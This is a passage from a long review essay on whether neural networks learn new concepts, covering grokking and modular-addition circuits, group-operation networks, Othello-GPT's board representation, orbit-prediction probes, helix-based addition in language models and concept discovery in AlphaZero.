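Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that if all sufficiently large networks learn universal concepts, unshared concepts should become less of a problem as networks grow. Concepts that people could never learn would then be rare. A concept could still be new to people for a time, because a network that models some part of the world better than we do may learn it first. Convergence would imply only that people could learn it too.

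Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider what follows if the concepts do not converge. They call a concept "alien" if it matters to a network's computation but people could never understand it. They hope that there are few or no such concepts, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Under this principle, people could understand a network's important behaviour if they had good explanations, enough time and aids to memory. They offer it as a conjecture and give no argument that it is true.

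### The points in dispute

The sceptics and the two camps that credit networks with concepts disagree about five things, and each calls for different evidence:

1. Does training build a mechanism that was absent from the data? Fodor's followers can grant that it does, since they object only to calling the result new in expressive power. Those who say that networks merely interpolate have more to lose. The clearest cases are small networks whose training data researchers know completely.
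2. Does the mechanism work as a concept? Boge expects it to fail on some task outside those the network has mastered, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect representations that support success on new cases. Researchers can test how far a representation carries over and what happens when they change it.
3. Do people lack the concept? Hewitt and colleagues expect many such cases, and a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis implies few lasting ones. Experts have to judge, because a researcher's failure to name a representation may only reflect the researcher's ignorance.
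4. Can people put it into words? A concept might need a new word, a long explanation or practice with examples, and an alien concept would resist all of these.
5. Does mathematics show any of this? A computer can check whether a proof is correct, and the literature records much of what mathematicians already knew. Neither determines whether a correct proof contains a new idea or a new combination of old ones.

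## What training builds: the network that learned modular addition

It is easiest to tell whether training builds a mechanism that was absent from the data when the task is small enough to write out in full. Addition modulo a prime number p is such a task. It works like ordinary addition, except that the answer is the remainder after division by p, so with p = 7 the sum of 3 and 5 is 1. People do the same with 12 when they work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The whole task fits in a table with p rows and p columns. Researchers can train a network on part of the table, test it on the rest, and study the weights to see how it gets its answers.

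### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tables like this. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. In one run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It had nearly memorised that half within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and approached 100% only after about a million steps.

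Power and colleagues called this grokking, after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for complete understanding. They found it by accident when a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* Engineers usually stop once a network has memorised its examples, because further training rarely helps.

The networks did not learn the rule behind every table. One they failed to learn was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Although this rule is short, they only memorised the entries they were trained on, even when those made up 95% of the table.

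### How the network adds

Power and colleagues noticed that some networks had arranged the numbers in a circle, but did not work out how the networks used the circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked this out for a simpler, one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They set p = 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those sums quickly, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to answer nearly all the others correctly.

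The algorithm places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wrap around the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. A full turn makes no difference to an angle, just as a multiple of p makes no difference to a sum modulo p. Writing w for 2πk/p, the network does the following:

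1. Its first weights convert a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few values of k.
2. Its middle layers combine these by two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Its output weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), using a third identity, and add up the scores for the different frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

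Step 2 requires multiplying one input by another. A weighted sum cannot do this, but a transformer's attention mechanism can, because it multiplies the information from each input by a factor that depends on the inputs.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. At k = 1 the two angles are about 154° and 257°. They add up to 411°, or 51° after a full turn, which is the angle of the number 1. There are three different frequencies for p = 7, and together they give these scores:

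| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 7, so every cosine is 1. For any wrong answer, the cosines add up to −0.5.

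With p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would separate the answers too weakly. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

### Evidence from weights and interventions

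The network could have produced the same answers with a different algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues examined its parts. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial strength in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the later layers used five of those. The output weights were almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. The predicted sum of cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

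The researchers then removed different parts of the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse. Keeping only those five lowered its loss by 70%, which means the remaining 5% of the variation was mostly noise. Four networks with different random starting weights each used a different set of three or four frequencies. When the researchers removed each network's own frequencies, its loss rose from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from giving every answer the same probability.

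This is better evidence than the ski-resort experiment, because the researchers wrote a formula for what the parts compute, and the network worked slightly better when they kept only what the formula describes.

### The circuit forms before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could check when it appeared during training. They defined two progress measures, which can change smoothly while accuracy on new sums stays low. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it stays low only while the network can rely on memorized answers.

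For the first 1,400 passes through the data, excluded loss fell and restricted loss stayed high, as expected from a network that is memorising. From then until pass 9,400, the ordinary losses on old and new sums barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was relying less on memory and more on the circle. The sudden improvement on new sums came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network removed its memorised answers, which had outweighed the general algorithm on new sums. Restricting the network to the key frequencies during training made it more accurate.

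The jump that looks from outside like a moment of insight was therefore the end of a long, gradual change. But as Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Someone who did not yet know that the frequencies mattered could not have computed either measure, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

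### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks solve the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. The other had constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply its inputs. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. The direction of the midpoint reveals the sum, and the resulting score for an answer c at one frequency is:

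|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two angles, or that plus a half turn, so the network has to double it to recover the sum. It can do this without multiplication because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two units can produce an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the units do this by jointly approximating an integral.

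The extra factor in the formula makes the two procedures easy to tell apart. In the example with p = 7, the pizza gives the right answer to 3 + 5 a score of 1.75, but it gives the right answer to 4 + 4, which is also 1, a score of 3. A clock would give both a 3. In the network with constant attention, the scores depended on the difference between a and b, as they do in the pizza. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre and has no clear direction. The network got only 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, so extra circles help with the pairs that a single circle handles badly.

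Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually. As it increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at higher strengths. The task and the data were the same throughout, so the data alone did not determine the procedure.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In one pizza network, for example, a unit that was strongly active for some number was also strongly active for the numbers four above and four below it, as if it tracked remainders after division by 4. Clock networks contained similar units. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues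 that clocks and pizzas differ in what they do after placing numbers on circles, where clocks add angles and pizzas add vectors. These claims are compatible because whether there are one or two algorithms depends on how much detail a description includes.

Many networks used neither procedure, which is a more serious gap. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had clearly circular representations, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and nobody has fully explained how those networks add.

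### Two accounts of permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third and can always be undone. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The result can depend on which reordering comes first, unlike in modular addition.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the clock to any finite group. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. Every finite group has a limited set of basic representations, called irreducible, from which all the others can be built. For modular addition, these are essentially rotations of the circle, one for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that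 networks store these matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For reorderings of five objects, two of the basic representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in a network's scores. Networks trained on the same task and data from different random starts used the same family of solutions but relied on different representations within it, which is a small caution for the Platonic representation hypothesis.

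Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is the single number 1 or −1. In their account, the units detect cosets, which are sets such as "all reorderings that move object 1 to fifth place". A unit adds one number for the first reordering and another for the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to the set. The outputs of enough units together identify the answer. If this is right, only whether the sum is zero matters, so replacing each unit's max(0, x) with |x| should help. When they made this change, the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence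 for matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had missed that the networks learned finite sets of vectors, such as the corners of a tetrahedron, which the matrices only rearrange. These sets connect the matrices to the cosets. To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every input. The program ran three times faster than trying them all, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. Wu and colleagues claimed only a step towards unifying them, which seems fairer because more than half the networks fell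 short of the 95% guarantee.

The researchers in this dispute knew all the possible inputs, could inspect every weight, and could draw on a century of mathematics about the task. They agreed that training had built an organised mechanism but still disagreed about what it represented. Nobody has these advantages with a large language model, so claims about what one represents deserve less confidence.

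### Why general structure replaces memorisation

The leading explanation of grokking is that two solutions compete during training. A memorised solution must store every example, so it needs more or larger weights as the training set grows. A general algorithm needs the same weights however many examples there are. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours the solution that needs fewer or smaller weights. Barez and colleagues report that this account predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised returns to memorising when researchers continue its training on a much smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, a network generalises late and only in part.

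Nanda and colleagues' results fit this account. Their networks learned the general algorithm without a stage of pure memorisation when trained on 60% or more of the table. When trained on 10% or 20%, they had still not generalised after 40,000 passes. The networks never grokked without weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. But weight decay cannot be essential in general, because Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in some runs without weight decay have a similar effect.

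A delay before success on new cases is weak evidence that a system has formed a concept. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the overall size of the weights, since networks can fit the training data at many sizes but do well on new data only within a certain range. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and to remove it on tasks like modular addition. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The general algorithm can also form with no delay.

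None of this explains why the general solution consists of sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find such features just because they could solve the task. It traces the frequencies to statistics of the training examples, which determine the largest terms in the early weight updates. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds that chance plays a role, because some features start out better placed than others and come to dominate. In two further stages, weight decay then removes the remaining features and sharpens the dominant ones. This would explain why networks with different random starts end up with different frequencies.

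*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves the most general result. For any finite group, each unit almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation under idealised training, with infinitely small steps and unlimited time. If real training behaves similarly, the symmetry of the task determines the structure, and the random starting weights determine only which parts of it a network uses. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies, and notes that it usually becomes visible in the last layer while the representations of the input numbers are still changing. Zhong and colleagues' many non-circular networks show that this regularity depends on the network's design, and that the theory does not yet cover every successful network.

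### Known mathematics in an unfamiliar form

The circle is new to the network in the sense defined earlier. Training produced a procedure for working out missing entries, which neither the table of sums nor the layout contained. A sceptic can rightly reply that the table already had the circle's symmetry, and a follower of Fodor that the layout allowed the solution from the start. The network was not interpolating, because the symbols had no order until training arranged them. Quanta Magazine also describes a University of Maryland experiment in which some of the training answers were wrong. The network first memorised the errors, but after grokking it gave the correct answers even to those sums.

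The network learned to represent a cyclic order, which is narrower than the concept of a number because it has no connection to counting or size. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same task when each number is replaced by a meaningless symbol. A network that has learned one has therefore learned the other under different names, and nothing inside it determines which of the two it is doing.

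The mathematics was already familiar to people. Trigonometric identities and the representation of groups by matrices are textbook material, and researchers could recognise the algorithm only because they knew them. The procedures may be new. Zhong and colleagues say the pizza algorithm had not been described before, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier account of their algorithm for groups. But nobody had much reason to look for such roundabout ways of doing easy sums, so the procedures are at most new arrangements of familiar ideas.

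Power and colleagues speculated that pictures of a network's internal structure might one day help people gain intuitions about new mathematical objects. Modular addition is a weak test of that hope because mathematicians already understood it well. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that it is "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks now do, and even the way large language models add ordinary numbers is less tidy. Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks are less well understood, since they add correctly in ways nobody has worked out. They may use an unfamiliar method or only an untidy mixture of familiar ones.

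## Whether the learned structure works as a concept or as a set of shortcuts

A network that adds numbers by a mixture of methods can give right answers without any single representation that works for every sum. Other networks may also score well on tests without having learned a concept, because enough narrow rules can produce the same answers on familiar cases. If a network has learned a concept, changing its representation of that concept should change the output in the way the concept implies. The concept should also carry over to new tasks that depend on it and still work on cases unlike those in training. A set of shortcuts should fail at least one of these tests.

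Shortcuts often pass the causal test. For example, altering a network's representation of sweater textures would alter its answers about sweaters. The other two tests are harder for a shortcut to pass, but as with Boge's proxies, the result depends on which tasks researchers try.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on colours that keep changing. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of the squares players had filled, in order. Each square was a separate symbol, and nothing in the data indicated that C4 is next to B4 or that there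 was a board. The network had to predict a legal next move, whether or not it was a good one.

After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never processed.

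The researchers then trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. If the network used it, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. The average was even lower, at 0.06, in a second set of tests on boards that no legal game could produce. Li and colleagues thus showed that the representation affects the network's predictions, including on boards outside the training data.

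Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the simpler "mine" and "yours" code described earlier. This code suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs have these labels. It also made editing easier. Adding one direction to the activations changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, and adding another removed a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. They also unexpectedly found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped.

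Othello-GPT seems to combine its internal representation of the board with simpler rules. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed late predictions as expected.

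*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which concluded that Othello-GPT works out the board's state with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. This is compatible with the editing experiments, which tested how the network uses its representation of the board after computing it. The rules may even be a sensible solution. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about sixty layers to replay a full game move by move, as a person would, and Othello-GPT had eight. Separate rules can still produce a representation that the rest of the network uses as a concept.

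In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them represented the board's layout, with similar features. These results don't show that the representation carries over to a new task.

### A test of what carries over

Vafa and colleagues designed a test for this, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the examples fit several. If a network has learned to think of Othello in terms of boards, it should prefer rules about boards when it learns something new from a few examples. The test works as follows:

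1. Choose the structure to look for, as a set of states and a rule that assigns a state to each input. In Othello the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Invent a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. For Othello, a coin toss gives each board a 0 or a 1, so two lists of moves that lead to the same board have the same output.
3. Train a copy of the network on 100 of these examples and record its outputs for other inputs.
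4. Repeat this with 100 such datasets, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. Compare the outputs for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

The comparison gives two scores:

respecting states = P(same output | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same output | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both measures are needed because a network that always outputs 1 respects states perfectly but distinguishes none of them. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test does not require researchers to guess how the network encodes the board, so the result would not have depended on whether they thought of "black" or of "mine".

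The Othello results were poor. A transformer whose top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same datasets, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to learn rules based on the board. Instead, it tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right legal moves, which is all that predicting moves requires.

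The network's design also affected the result. In a simpler task, an agent steps left or right along a line of five positions. All the networks Vafa and colleagues tried predicted legal steps perfectly, but the transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

These scores are compatible with the successful edits of Othello-GPT's board, because a network can represent the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it first when it learns something else. The coin tosses make the test unusually severe, because the output for one board doesn't help predict the output for similar boards. Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, where the earlier training raised the transformer's accuracy at saying which colour had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%, and at comparing black's discs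 in the top and bottom halves of the board from 85.5% to 96.5%. The network therefore carried over some of what it had learned about Othello, but less than it would have with a full concept of the board.

### Planets without gravity

The same researchers tested whether a network could get from orbits to gravity. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which predicted their positions well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

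F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, the concept of force also applies to problems that don't involve planets.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. They then applied the inductive bias probe, using the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities as the state. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

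Vafa and colleagues tested the network more directly by training it further on forces. After training on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses and positions and only copied from the most similar known cases.

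A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the path alone may not give a network enough information to work out the force. To address this, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it failed as well. The evidence is therefore strong that the network did not apply Newton's law, but weaker that it applied a different law to each sample, because a formula search may return a different formula each time if the predictions are mostly noise.

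Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of the vectors it learned for these symbols explained only 86% of the variation in true position. Under this readout, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A network without accurate distances cannot compute a force that depends on distance. This may not be the whole explanation. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers may have recovered them in some less direct form.

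More training data would help only slowly. In small experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation roughly followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of symbols and D the amount of training data. Doubling both makes the map slightly worse. Reducing the number of symbols helped far more than enlarging the network's vectors, which made little difference beyond about eight dimensions.

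Liu and colleagues then gave networks the raw coordinates, with some noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, a network fitted an ellipse to the points and continued it, much as Kepler would have done. When they limited the network to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. Physics suggests why this might work. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

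next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

so a network that receives only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, which the force determines.

This shows that transformers can form something like Newton's concept, and that a network may fail to form it because an easier method also predicts the data. The network's discovery is less impressive than Newton's because researchers who already knew the law limited the network to the information the law uses. Their simplified orbits also had a star of fixed mass, whereas the stars' masses varied in the earlier study. A network that represents a force may still not use it in a new task.

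Newton's law appears many times in the training data of general-purpose language models, so their challenge is to recognise where it applies rather than to discover it. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet around a sun, with the force at 10 of 450 points, and asked them to predict the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Within one system the answer is a constant divided by the squared distance from the sun, but most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, covering five solar systems and three models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. The 2026 experiments of Liu and colleagues change the interpretation of the orbit study, but they used small networks built for the purpose, so they don't show how the latest language models would do.

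### How language models add

Arithmetic is a better place to look for concepts inside language models, because researchers can compare a model's behavior with exact answers. The small networks that learned modular addition placed numbers on circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a related structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right and the other two got about 80%.

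In their account, the models represent a number a by a line and several circles at once:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Each circle records a remainder, so the circle with T = 10 records the last digit. To add 27 and 85, a model could start at 7 on that circle and move 5 steps to reach 2. On the circle with T = 100, it could start at 27 and move 85 steps to reach 12. The line gives the rough size of the sum, which distinguishes 112 from 12.

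To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model an addition problem, replaced its activations for the first number with the helix values for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J it rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activations for that number. The rise was 6.13 with a standard statistical summary of the activations and 3.09 with a fit using ordinary powers of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the helix for addition.

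The helix also worked on other problems, but not equally well. For subtracting 23, it was nearly as effective as the real activations (7.05 against 7.45). For multiplying by 1.5, it was much less effective than the real activations (5.16 against 7.86) and did worse than the statistical summary, so the model must also use something else about numbers when multiplying.

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models and, as Kantamneni and Tegmark report, concluded that the models add using heuristics in particular neurons, with no definite algorithm. This rival account may partly describe the same thing as Kantamneni and Tegmark's. They found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall with the same periods as the circles. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 2 looks like a narrow rule on its own, but it could also be one of many that take input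 from the circle for the last digit.

The accounts differ on whether one compact description covers all these neurons, and the evidence that one does is incomplete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their formula, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. The rest may come from heuristics that the helix doesn't capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not find the exact step that combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. All three models did worse on larger numbers, which an ideal version of the algorithm would handle as well as small ones. The helix therefore looks like a real but limited concept of number, used alongside other methods that nobody has fully described.

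### Right answers from fractured representations

Some researchers suspect that training normally produces such mixtures. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that networks tend to develop fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured when the network handles what should be one concept with several separate and partly redundant pieces, and entangled when things that should be independent influence each other. GPT-J's representation of numbers may be fractured, since it changes abruptly at 100. If GPT-J learned a new fact about numbers from two-digit examples, it might not apply that fact to three-digit numbers.

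Ordinary test scores cannot reveal this problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes it as a gap between observation and intervention: two networks give the same outputs on normal data but respond differently when someone changes their internal states. Kumar and colleagues' proposal is therefore compatible with the orbit network's excellent predictions and could help explain why that network failed on forces. But the proposal is a hypothesis about a general tendency, and the Othello results count against a strong version of it. If the squares of the board had been badly entangled, changing one disc would have disturbed the network's predictions in many other ways.

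Kumar and colleagues challenge the belief that representations improve as networks grow, for which they cite the Platonic representation hypothesis. Some evidence favours that belief. In their task of naming things from descriptions, Xu and colleagues also varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. In LLaMA3-70B, a large model, the similarities between concepts stayed almost the same whether the prompt contained 24 or 120 examples (correlation 0.97). A badly fractured set of concepts would probably have shifted more. Across the models they compared, those whose concepts were arranged more like LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tasks (correlation 0.83).

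A correlation between better-organised concepts and higher scores is weaker evidence than an intervention, because larger models with more training data may have both without one causing the other. A stronger test would be to change how a large model represents one concept and check whether its answers change consistently across many unrelated tasks.

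## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Experiments on Othello boards, gravity and addition could show at most that a network had learned what people already understood. Chess allows a harder test because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game only by playing against itself, plays better than any person. If it has chess concepts that people lack, the best human players should be able to recognise them as unfamiliar, and perhaps learn them.

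AlphaZero has two parts. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, going deeper into the promising ones, and the program plays the move it has explored most. During training, the network learns to predict the search's preferences π and the final result z of each game by lowering

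loss = (z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

plus a penalty on large weights. Nothing in this formula rewards the network for representing chess as people do.

### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero represents human chess concepts to a large extent. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for a wide range of these concepts, from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to broader ones, such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Each probe was a weighted sum with most weights at zero. Many probes predicted a concept more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw position, so the network had computed something relevant to the concept.

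The researchers repeated this for every block of layers and for many stages of training to chart where and when each concept became readable. Many concepts became readable at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. The journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* adds that the network's knowledge of openings developed rapidly in the same period. McGrath and colleagues also tried to use sets of human concepts to predict the network's estimate of a game's result. Early on, the best predictor was material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only much later. A second training run developed in a very similar way, though neither repeated the history of human chess.

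This is good evidence that some human concepts come from the game rather than from human habits. The vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared had all learned from human-produced data, whereas AlphaZero had only the rules. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The probes also reconstructed the concepts incompletely. What they missed could include concepts that people do not have, or the probes could simply be imperfect.

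### From a preferred line to a vector

A probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed a method that needs no labels. The team, which included Been Kim, wanted to find concepts in the machine-only part of her diagram. They defined a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They looked only for concepts that a direction in activation space can represent and that lead to a plan lasting several moves.

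The researchers first chose positions where such a concept might matter, as Schut (2025) describes in the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*. AlphaZero played 1,308 games from varied openings. The researchers then compared two late versions of the program, 75 points apart on Elo, the chess rating scale. They kept 3,974 positions where the two versions chose different moves and the difference mattered by the stronger version's evaluation.

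For each position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rates lower. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of an inferior one. The method looks for a vector v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

v · z is the projection of the activations onto v, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the inferior one. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those may have been arbitrary. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes irrelevant information.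 The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

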